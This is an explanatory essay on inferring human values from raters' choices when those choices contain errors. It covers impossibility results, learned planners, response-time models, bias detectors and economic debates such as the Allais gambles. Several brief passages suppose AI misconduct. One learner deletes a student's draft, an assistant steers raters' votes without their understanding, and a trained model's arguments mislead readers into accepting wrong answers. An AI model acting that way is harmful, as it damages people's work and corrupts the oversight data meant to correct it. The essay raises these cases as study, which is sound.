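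These results show that people bring prior beliefs to the task, but not that those beliefs help them tell values from errors. One of the programmed players always took the option that gave it fewer points. Stanley and colleagues describe this player as masochistic, but a player who wanted points and always chose wrongly would have behaved identically. Participants only had to predict the player's choices, so they did not need to decide which explanation was right. The estimates of people's real motives depend on a similar assumption, because they come from a Boltzmann model, which treats errors as random. If students systematically misread the pay-offs, their errors would appear in the estimates as a motive.

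### Teaching a learner what counts as a mistake

A learner could try to infer people's shared assumptions from examples. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) imagines giving it a few labelled cases, such as a scenario in which anchoring is a bias, and a few general statements, such as that people are at least weakly rational. In the optimistic scenario, these are enough for the learner to distinguish preferences, beliefs and biases. It can then use everything people have written about human psychology.

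Without such a start, the learner has no reason to assume those writings are true. To the learner, a psychology paper on anchoring is just more human behaviour, and a learner that could already predict what psychologists write would learn nothing from it. Similarly, we treat a dishonest politician's speech as evidence of what the politician is trying to achieve, not as a source of facts.

In the pessimistic scenario, a few labels don't generalize to new cases because preferences and biases don form natural groups. For example, Armstrong considers anchoring more like a taste than like hindsight bias. The learner would do well on cases similar to its examples but make large mistakes elsewhere, and making it more intelligent wouldn't help, because the problem would be in the categories. Horter and colleagues' method, in which a language model is used to find comparisons affected by bias, depends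 on something like the optimistic scenario. The model has learned from human writing which patterns people call biases, and it may be less reliable where people disagree or have written little.

Armstrong has also proposed starting from simple preferences of the form "A is better than B". As *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the proposal, the learner would collect these preferences, each with the picture of the world that the person had in mind at the time. It would then sort them by level, placing preferences about one's own preferences higher, and combine them from the top down. The rules for sorting and combining are themselves normative assumptions.

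### Looking inside the planner

The theorem concerns behaviour, so evidence about how the brain produces that behaviour might help separate errors from values. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These two rewards are exact opposites, and the call fits both. If we could read Alice's thinking as a computer program, we could resolve the ambiguity by checking whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

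This works only if we know what the parts of the program mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might not represent that chance, and a brain has no labelled variables. Evidence about the brain could still show, for instance, that nobody acts from a giant table of responses with no goals behind it, which would count against the indifferent planner. But we would still have to decide which signals in the brain represent what a person values and which represent habit or craving.

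Using evolution to separate errors from values treats what evolution selected for as what the person wants. If biases are efficient shortcuts for the surroundings in which people evolved, we could work out what the planner was designed to do. But Christiano points out that the likeliest principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what we want an AI system to pursue on our behalf.

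### What an assumption about the planner buys

Practical learners assume one planner, such as the Boltzmann model, or a small family of planners, rather than searching through all possible ones. This excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, but it still allows something close to the greedy explanation, because a flexible reward model can give a high reward to whatever raters pick. Xing proved that any set of rewards fits again if the learner lets a rater's default tendency vary freely from pair to pair. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find assumptions just strong enough for data to supply the rest. They mention one promising attempt, which starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's behaviour.

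*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows how much depends on the assumption. It considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. An observer sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed each film.

One possible assumption is that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then use a simple rule that gives a reward of 1 to the person's latest choice and 0 to everything else. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a system that follows this rule loses at most 1 more in total than the person does. The greedy explanation uses the same reward, and the no-regret assumption justifies it because someone without regret nearly always ends up choosing the best option.

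An observer who sees only what a person chooses learns nothing about how much they value the other options. Someone who always watches thrillers might value thrillers at 1 and comedies at 0, or both at 0.5. Further observation would not distinguish these cases, so the observer couldn't tell whether the person would mind if thrillers became unavailable.

The other assumption is that the person follows the Boltzmann model with a known β, and that their own estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. An observer can then infer the gaps between rewards from how often the person still makes mistakes. Suppose the reward for a thriller is 1 higher than for a comedy and β is 1, but the person chooses at random for the first 100 films. After that, they pick thrillers 73% of the time. An observer who infers the gap from the overall share of thrillers would estimate it at about 0.89 after 1,000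 films and 0.99 after 10,000. The paper proves that the average error shrinks like this in general, although the guarantee becomes weak if the person hardly ever chooses some of the options.

The paper acknowledges that real people don't fit the Boltzmann model, since choosing with exactly these probabilities requires exact knowledge of the rewards. Both assumptions also hold only if people come to favour what they value, which isn't true of a smoker who wishes to quit.

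## Extra data and better questions that help separate errors from values

Choices alone don't determine which part of a rater's behaviour is error, so learning values from them requires an assumption about how raters turn their values into choices. The assumption can be weaker if there is also data on what people were trying to achieve in some tasks, how long they took over each answer, or which answers look like familiar mistakes. Researchers can also ask questions that people find easier to answer well. This extra evidence rules out some wrong explanations of the choices but leaves others that fit just as well.

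### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) illustrates the danger of assuming the wrong bias with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a system acting on that inference might delete the draft so the student could write it again.

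Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a plan of action. Such a network can learn to imitate many kinds of planning error. But by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the planner and the reward can't be learned together without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks and added one of two further assumptions.

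Their first algorithm is given the person's reward for some of the tasks. It trains the network on those tasks until the network's plans match the person's. It then freezes the network and, for each remaining task, searches for the reward that makes the network produce the person's plan.

The second algorithm works without any known rewards but assumes that the person is nearly competent. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then uses the network to estimate the rewards. Finally, it adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the person's behaviour better.

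The test used 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. One simulated person planned perfectly. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naively and one with foresight, and another looked only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one overestimated how reliably its moves would work and the other underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The learner received complete plans for 8,000 grids, and the first algorithm also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score was the true reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The following figures average the published results separately over the six noise-free people and the six noisy ones.

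| Assumption about the person | Method of planning | People without noise | Noisy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | Neural network | 87% | 47% |
| Boltzmann planner | Neural network | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | Neural network | 87% | 92% |
| Nearly perfect planner, adjusted to fit | Neural network | 87% | 86% |
| Perfect planner | Exact calculation | 96% | 48% |

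Each standard assumption did badly on one type of person, while the two algorithms did well on both types. But for people whose choices had no noise, learning the planner was no better than assuming a perfect one. Shah and colleagues suggest that the task was forgiving, because a biased person who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and a system needs to know little else.

The last row shows how much the neural network lowered the scores. It could only approximate planning, and its mistakes distorted the inferred rewards. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, an exact calculation scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the two algorithms. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their conclusion holds for the simulated people without noise, but for noisy people, an exact calculation based on the wrong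 assumption did far worse than a learned approximation.

The assumption of near-competence was essential. Without the initial training on a perfect planner, the second algorithm's score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with the initial training. It had found a planner and a reward that together fitted the behaviour, but the reward was useless by itself.

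Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and assuming one particular bias. One later example is Kim and colleagues' model of pedestrians and drivers, which learns how far ahead people plan but not every other way they might go wrong.

For raters, the tasks with known rewards could be questions with an answer key, such as sums or programs with reliable tests. If raters overrate length by 1.85 on these, we would have the correction that the career-advice example needs, provided that length misleads raters equally in both kinds of task. If only 0.5 of the 1.85 were a mistake in career advice, and raters valued the rest as useful detail, response B would really be better by 0.35. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

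### Response times and the drift-diffusion model

A rater who answers at once and a rater who hesitates for a minute may choose the same option. Psychologists often explain such differences in response time with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The evidence starts at zero and moves up or down at random, with an average speed v, called the drift. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches a threshold a and B if it reaches −a, and a cautious person has a high threshold.

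With random movement of standard size, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the probability of choosing A and the mean time as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)), mean time = (a/v) tanh(av).

When the drift v is zero, the mean response time is a². If the drift equals the reward gap, the first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a, so more cautious raters, who have a larger a, choose more reliably. Choices alone identify only the product of a and v, but response times depend on a and v in a different way.

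| Rater | Threshold a | Drift v | Chooses A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty, with a clearer preference | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Cautious, with a weaker preference | 2 | 0.25 | 73% | 3.70 |

To recover the drift, we can score each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1. The average score is tanh(av), and dividing it by the mean time gives v/a. The log-odds of choosing A are 2av. Multiplying v/a by the log-odds gives 2v², which we can solve for v and then a. For the hasty rater, the average score is 0.46, so v/a is 0.46/0.92 = 0.5. The log-odds are 1, so 2v² = 0.5 and v = 0.5.

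Response times can distinguish a careful rater who finds two options nearly equal from one who clicks carelessly. Both split their choices evenly, but on a tie, a rater with a threshold of 1 takes 1 unit of time on average, while a rater with a threshold of 0.2 takes 0.04.

Response times also help when preferences are strong. With a threshold of 1, a rater makes a mistake about once in 400 choices if the gap is 3, and once in 3,000 if it is 4. Distinguishing these gaps using choices alone would take thousands of answers. But the mean response time falls from 0.33 to 0.25, which can be detected with far fewer answers. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the error of a choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while the error of their time-based estimate grows much more slowly.

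### Why time does not separate the gap from attention

Drift, the rate at which useful evidence builds up, depends on what the rater notices as well as on how different the options are. If drift is attention multiplied by the reward gap, response times are ambiguous in the same way as choices, because low drift could come from either little attention or a small gap.

In the earlier example, raters paid full attention to a small difference between two poems but mostly missed a large difference between two programs. The drift is 0.1 in both cases, so with a threshold of 0.5, raters choose the better option 52.5% of the time and take an average time of 0.25 for either pair. The full distribution of response times is also the same, so collecting more response times can't help distinguish the two cases.

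Xing is more optimistic and argues that response time is enough to distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that raters have failed to resolve. This holds if inattentive raters stop early, because their low threshold shortens their response times, but not if they read for as long as everyone else and still miss the difference.

Xing's evidence comes from an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap on every trial. Mean response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about the signed gap. It gave only 0.0001 bits about the gap's size, compared with 0.035 bits from a single response time. Identifying one of four equally likely sizes takes 2 bits, so one response time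 gives little information, but many together could give more.

In the same experiment, a given gap affected the log-odds six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive. Xing treats this as variation in β, which could come from attention, effort or eyesight. The angle was always in plain view, so the experiment doesn't test the case of the hidden bug, where a large gap looks small.

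The researchers also tracked where people looked. When the gap was the same, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step in actual quality. Gaze might therefore help estimate a rater's default tendency, but people may look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.

### Mixed groups and real annotation times

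Response times can also reveal a strongly held minority view. Suppose everyone has a threshold of 1, three-quarters of raters prefer A with a drift of 0.5, and the rest prefer B with a drift of 3. A wins 55% of the votes, but the average drift favours B by 0.375. From the votes alone, we couldn't tell this case from one where everyone slightly prefers A.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to recover the average drift even if each rater is anonymous and answers only once. They score each choice as 1 or −1, multiply the score by a weight that depends on the response time, and average the results. With a threshold of 1, an answer after 0.25 units of time has a weight of 3, and one after 1 unit has a weight of 0.16. They prove that the average is correct whatever the mix of preferences, and that if all raters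 share the same threshold, it can also be recovered from the response times.

The method worked on simulated data and on data from an experiment in which people chose between earlier and later payments. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) had already found that response times improved predictions for choices of this kind. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which fixes the threshold in advance, proves that choices alone can't always adapt a reward model to an unfamiliar type of person, and that adding response times can overcome this.

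The shared threshold is a strong assumption because it treats everyone as equally cautious. A hasty person's quick answers are then mistaken for a strong preference. Averaging drifts across people also treats each drift as a measure of how much that person cares, but neither choices nor response times can show that one person's drift of 3 matters six times as much as another's drift of 0.5.

Raters have to read chatbot responses before choosing between them. Sawarni and colleagues point out that the time taken before a decision begins may depend on the text. A long response could therefore slow the rater down and make a clear preference look weak.

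*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on a weaker assumption, that faster answers reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar judgements, such as those by one rater. If a rater judges one pair in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, the method trains the reward model to give the first pair the larger difference in reward. It doesn't need a formula connecting seconds to rewards, and it doesn't mistake a consistently slow rater's preferences for weak ones.

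In simulations where each group of raters worked at its own speed, ResponseRank matched the standard Bradley–Terry method with only 61% to 83% of the data. But on MultiPref, a real dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses, ranking by response time gave poor results, even with separate groups for each rater and for responses of different lengths. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because MultiPref's raters also filled in categories and wrote justifications, which added to the recorded times.

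Other signs of preference strength did better on the same data. Ranking pairs by how far four raters agreed improved the score on a separate test of reward models by 3 percentage points. Using the raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Agreement is only a partial substitute for response time, since raters can also agree because they share a bias. ResponseRank has a similar weakness when one rater rushes some answers and considers others carefully, because it treats the rushed ones as the strongest preferences.

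The case for using response times in RLHF so far rests mainly on theory, simulations and studies of simpler choices than those raters make about chatbots. But recording response times takes almost no extra effort, and a dataset in which raters simply choose one response would test their usefulness more fairly.

### Estimating bias in each answer

A learner could also judge each answer separately and give less weight to those that look mistaken. Horter and colleagues do this by asking a language model for D, its estimate of the probability that bias influenced the rater's choice. They then set

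β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 has a β of 0.05.

Lowering β equally for every comparison never reversed the verdict in the career-advice example, but lowering it selectively can. Suppose the detector gives D = 0.8 to the 70 votes for B, the worse response, and D = 0.2 to the 30 votes for A. A learner that starts with even odds between "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1" ends with odds of about 9 × 10^10 to 1 in favour of A. With these settings, one vote with D = 0.2 outweighs 20 votes with D = 0.8. If every rater had chosen B, however, no positive β could have made the learner favour A.

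Horter and colleagues tested the method on two collections of questions designed to provoke biases. The first, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, such as the sunk-cost fallacy. The second, which they call CogBias, supplied about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. They reduced every question to a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They then trained a reward model on these choices and a language model on the reward model's scores.

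On the small BRU test, the trained model answered correctly 49% of the time, compared with about 10% when β was fixed. For CogBias, the proportion of biased choices was also varied.

| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model was correct 42.4% of the time. Training with the detector therefore improved the model's accuracy even when five-sixths of the choices were wrong.

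In the first row, the choices are split evenly between the two answers to every question, so they contain no information about which answer is correct. The improvement there came from the detector, which was 82.2% accurate on a separate set of pairs. The experiment shows that a good detector can make up for bad ratings, but not that the method can extract values from ratings when the detector can't already identify the better answer.

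Another test supports this reading. When the detector judged only whether a question was likely to provoke bias, not whether the chosen answer was biased, accuracy on BRU stayed at 9.4%. Knowing that a question often provokes bias doesn't help the learner unless it can also tell which answers were biased. Improvement on individual biases also depended on the detector's accuracy. The trained model improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β where the detector was more than 85% accurate, but by at most 1 point for the four biases where the detector was close to guessing.

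The CogBias detector also needed labelled examples. For some biases, it consistently identified the wrong answer as the biased one, so the researchers used 20 labelled cases of each bias to find out when to reverse its scores. Someone had already decided what counted as an error in those cases. BRU's detector needed no such correction, but the questions still came with an answer key. In both cases, the labels contain the normative assumption, and the learner applies it to new cases.

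This is reasonable for the conjunction fallacy, where someone rates "a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "a bank teller". Few people would defend that answer after seeing the argument. For career advice, the detector would have to tell a mistaken preference for the longer response from a wish for more detail. If it got this wrong, it could overturn a sincere 19-to-1 majority. Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret people's choices only where long-established experiments have found that people choose less rationally.

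### Asking about what the person overlooked

Better questions can prevent some errors instead of correcting them afterwards. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might carefully keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to people. A standard learner would infer that the distance to people hardly matters. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) treat this inattention as a gap in the teaching and have the robot ask about it.

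The robot first sorts the features of the task into three groups. It uses how much each feature varies in the demonstrations to identify which ones the person taught well and which they neglected, and it uses a language model to pick out irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple. It keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have values near zero. It then chooses the pairs of movements from which it can learn the most. Since most of its uncertainty concerns the neglected features, the two movements in a pair tend to differ in those features.

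The robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the user to concentrate on that. Suppose movement A passes 10 cm farther from a person than movement B but 20 cm closer to the laptop, and the user values both distances equally, so B is better overall. A user who concentrates only on the person chooses A, and the robot correctly learns that the distance to people matters. But if the user ignores the instruction and chooses B, the robot wrongly infers that they want the coffee closer to people.

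In simulations without explanations, sorting the features first raised the robot's reward after five questions by an average of 13% across 20 settings. With explanations, the robot learned quickly at first, but its performance later declined when only one feature had been neglected. Answers about one feature contain no information about how to balance it against the others.

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task. Sorting the features and explaining the questions each improved the inferred reward, and doing both improved it by more than the sum of the separate effects. People also found the questions easier to answer with an explanation. The researchers told the participants what the robot should aim for, so we know that the method helped people to convey a given reward, but we don't know how well it would work for people who were still making up their minds. The researchers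 also gave the robot the correct sorting of the features. If the robot wrongly decided that a person had neglected a feature, it would throw away good evidence about that feature.

A similar system for chatbot raters might detect that their comparisons of programs rarely depend on safety, then have them compare two programs that differ mainly in safety. But it would need a list of features that included safety, and chatbot responses differ in far more ways than paths across a table do.

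### Proposals small enough to judge

Zhu and colleagues model people who accept or refuse an assistant's suggestions. In their model, suggestions of different sizes can show whether someone dislikes a change or finds it too hard to check.

The person in the earlier example accepted a large change only 18% of the time, although they would have liked the result. Someone who can check the change easily but dislikes it by 1.5 would accept it just as rarely. The assistant can tell these two people apart by dividing the change into three equal steps. The first person accepts a step 62% of the time, because small changes are much easier to check. The second person dislikes each step by 0.5 and accepts it 38% of the time.

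Zhu and colleagues built a planner that looks two proposals ahead and considers how each possible answer would change its beliefs about the person. They tested it on a simulated task with a shared corridor leading to four branches, one of which the user secretly preferred. The assistant had five proposals to lead the user to the end of that branch. When large moves were hard to evaluate, the planner succeeded 51.5% of the time. A planner that also learned about the user but considered only the next step succeeded 21.5% of the time, and one that knew the user's preferences and limits from the start succeeded 99%.

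A second task tested whether the planner's advantage came from learning. The assistant could make two proposals, and could use the first either to learn the user's preference or to suggest a final goal. The planner always used the first proposal to learn and succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a version that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first answer.

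The planner's advantage over simpler methods disappeared when the simulated users could judge large changes more easily. The assistant also had a way to measure the distance between two states, and the rule that evaluation difficulty grew with the square of that distance. Edits to real documents have no such obvious measure. For example, a one-line change to a program can be harder to check than a hundred lines of new comments. Splitting a change into steps can also alter its value, since a half-reorganised essay may be worse than either the old version or the new one.

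### AI help for raters

Good questions won't help much if raters can't see the difference that matters. An AI assistant might point it out, for instance by warning that one of two programs sometimes deletes a file. Xing argues that such help is valuable to the extent that it increases attention to important differences.

Xing's formula also shows how helping raters can become steering them. For the two programs, whose rewards differ by 5, a warning that raised attention (β) from 0.02 to 0.5 would raise the share of raters choosing the better one from 52.5% to 92%. But an assistant that recommended the better program could produce identical votes by shifting the default tendency (η) by 2.4, without anyone understanding the fault.

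The difference would appear when the assistant was wrong. If it recommended the worse program just as persuasively, and raters still paid little attention to the code, only 9% of them would choose the better one. Researchers could test for this by having the assistant sometimes argue for the worse response in pairs where they already know which is better. Raters who understood the evidence should resist the bad advice more often.

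An assistant's help can distort raters' judgement even when everything it points out is true. Merker and colleagues' explanations focus people on one feature, and one participant was unsure how much to prioritise it over the others. An assistant that always pointed out factual errors and never mentioned tone might lead raters to undervalue tone. The learner could allow for this if the data included what the assistant had drawn attention to, but a standard RLHF dataset records only the final choice.

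The assistant may also share the faults of the system the raters are judging, especially if developers trained both on similar ratings. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, readers who saw a model's argument for its answer accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. Test pairs would therefore need to include errors that the assistant tends to miss, and finding those errors requires a way to check answers without relying on the assistant or the raters it helps.

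## What makes one preference the true one

Any method of correcting raters needs a standard for what counts as an error. Sometimes the standard is uncontroversial. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of energy companies that sell an identical product under complicated tariffs. Customers who overpay have made a mistake, because nobody wants to pay extra for the same electricity. There is no comparable standard for whether a rater should prefer encouraging career advice to practical advice. Economists and philosophers have proposed several standards for such cases, and they disagree about a famous pair of choices between gambles.

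### The Allais gambles

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the gambles in 1952. In a dollar version that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed two years later, a person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4.

| Gamble | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
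| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose 1 and 4. In expected-utility theory, a rational person gives each outcome a utility, which works like a reward, and picks the gamble with the highest average utility. If u stands for utility, choosing 1 over 2 requires

u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.89 u($500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($500,000) from both sides gives

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

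Choosing 4 over 3 requires

0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000) + 0.89 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) turns this into the exact opposite of the previous line. No utilities fit both choices.

Suppose a learner assumes that people choose by expected utility with Boltzmann noise. The difference in expected utility is the same for both pairs, so the learner must assign the safer gamble the same probability in each. If someone always chose 1 and 4, the best-fitting probability would be 50%. The learner would conclude that this person was indifferent and choosing at random, despite their consistent choices.

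Savage defended expected-utility theory, but he too chose Gambles 1 and 4 at first. He then imagined the gambles as a draw from 100 lottery tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 under both Gambles 1 and 2, and nothing under both 3 and 4, so he decided that they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, Gambles 1 and 3 always pay $500,000, while 2 and 4 pay nothing on one ticket and $2,500,000 on ten. Both choices therefore depended only on whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and said that he had corrected an error. He was applying what he called the sure-thing principle, the rule that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them.

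Allais thought the original choices were rational. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, argues that later economists misremembered the example as evidence about how people behave, when Allais meant it as an argument about how a rational person may behave. A very prudent person can take Gamble 1 because they value certainty. Neither Gamble 3 nor 4 offers certainty, so the same person can reasonably accept a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize.

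Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put the dispute to ordinary people in 1974. In their first experiment, 29 people chose, read an argument against their choice, and chose again. Mongin reports that 17 of them chose Allais's way the second time. In a second experiment, 39 other people rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but mostly chose Savage's way. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results.

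Both experiments were small and used imaginary money. In a later repetition of the first, with 147 people and small real payments, about 41% broke the sure-thing principle before reading the opposing argument, and about the same share afterwards. Of the 61 later violations, 50 followed Allais's pattern. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, found more support for Savage by asking people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. Of their participants, 83% wanted to follow the sure-thing principle. Three-quarters of those people then broke it, and when they saw the conflict, 34% of them changed their choices and 16% gave up the rule. The rest left the conflict unresolved. Some people evidently regard the Allais choices as a mistake and others don't, even after thinking about them.

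### Choice as the standard

In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), the economist Paul Samuelson tried to base the theory of demand on what people buy, without assuming anything about their minds. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they have revealed a preference for the first. Samuelson required only that the person be consistent, never buying the second basket when they could afford the first.

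If preference is just a pattern of choice, a person can be inconsistent but can hardly be mistaken about what they prefer. The Allais choices aren't even inconsistent in Samuelson's sense, because no gamble appears in both pairs. A learner that followed this standard would record that the person prefers 1 to 2 and 4 to 3, and would look for a model of gambles that allows both. Samuelson sided with Savage against Allais, but he needed a further principle about rational choice to do so.

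The standard is hard to apply when people choose differently between the same options. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and then asked at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which value is wrong.

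Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the standard and accept that it sometimes gives no answer. They count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Someone who valued a mug at $3.12 when choosing between it and money, and at $7.12 when selling it, would be better off with the mug than with $2, and better off with $8 than with the mug. The mug and $5 would be unranked. Bernheim stresses that this approach defines welfare by choice itself, not by any well-being or goals behind the choice.

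Bernheim and Rangel then allow an analyst to remove choices made under suspect conditions, which are those that impair someone's ability to take in information or do what they intend. Suppose a rater picks response A over B whenever there is time to read both, whichever appears first, but picks B when given ten seconds. The analyst can't rank the two responses using all of these choices, but can rank A above B after removing the ten-second ones.

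A learner would have trouble with the word "never", because even a fairly reliable rater makes mistakes. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a rater facing a gap of 4 is 84% likely to choose wrongly at least once in 100 comparisons. One mistake would erase the ranking, so a learner would need to combine this standard with a model of noise.

Someone also has to decide which conditions are suspect. Infante and colleagues describe another experiment, in which workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy. Hunger might impair the choice, or it might remind people how much they enjoy chocolate. For the Allais gambles, any impairment is hard to find, because people know all the probabilities and can take their time. Bernheim and Rangel's standard therefore supports keeping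 both choices.

### What a better-informed person would want

If a rater approves a program without noticing that it deletes files, few people would say that the rater wanted their files deleted. Philosophers have tried to explain this by defining what is good for a person in terms of what they would want if they knew more. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asked what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is a dehydrated traveller who craves milk, which would be hard to digest. With full knowledge, the traveller would want his actual self to choose clear liquids.

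The two definitions can give a learner different targets. A programmer who understood every line of a program would have no use for explanatory comments, so a desire for comments might not survive Brandt's procedure. But that programmer could want their actual, less knowledgeable self to have the comments, so the comments would be an improvement under Railton's definition.

Behavioural economists use a similar idea, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest that a learner could move in this direction by modelling people as using limited mental resources sensibly, and by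 giving more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer. They hope this would avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. But it assumes that longer thought brings people closer to what they value. The slower, less typical answers in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiments suggest that it doesn't always do so.

Purification can be done by calculation. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, guided only by the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey. The doctor fits a model in which the patient distorts probabilities. The doctor then replaces the distorted probabilities with the real ones and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility.

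Suppose someone facing the Allais gambles has utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.8 for $500,000 and 1 for $2,500,000, and treats chances of 10%, 11% and 99% as if they were 19%, 20% and 91%. Gamble 2 offers a 99% chance of at least $500,000, including a 10% chance of $2,500,000, so its distorted value is 0.19 × 1 + (0.91 − 0.19) × 0.8 ≈ 0.77.

| Probabilities used | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
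|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| As stated | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The person chooses 1 and 4, but after the correction they "really" prefer 2 and 4. Savage's reasoning would lead them to 1 and 3 instead. He decided by comparing $500,000 for certain with a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, and if this person treats 10 in 11 as 72%, they will take the certain prize. Since Savage's comparison also included a certain prize, the attraction of certainty could have influenced his answer too.

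### The inner rational agent

This kind of correction treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and is meant to recover what the inner agent wants. Infante and colleagues think this agent may not exist, and there is no psychological evidence for it. Some economists identify it with the slow, reflective part of the mind, but that part probably evolved as an addition to older, automatic processes. There is no particular reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences without those processes.

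Their main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is identical to Joe but has unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. But these facts may not settle whether health or enjoyment matters more, and SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. Acting on that feeling would not break any rule of good reasoning. Removing all of Joe's limitations might therefore leave his choices just as dependent on the display.

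The same argument applies to the calculation for the Allais gambles. That calculation treats people as if they held false beliefs about probability, even though they have just read the true probabilities and would repeat them correctly if asked. The distorted probabilities describe their choices well, but this is not evidence that they reasoned wrongly.

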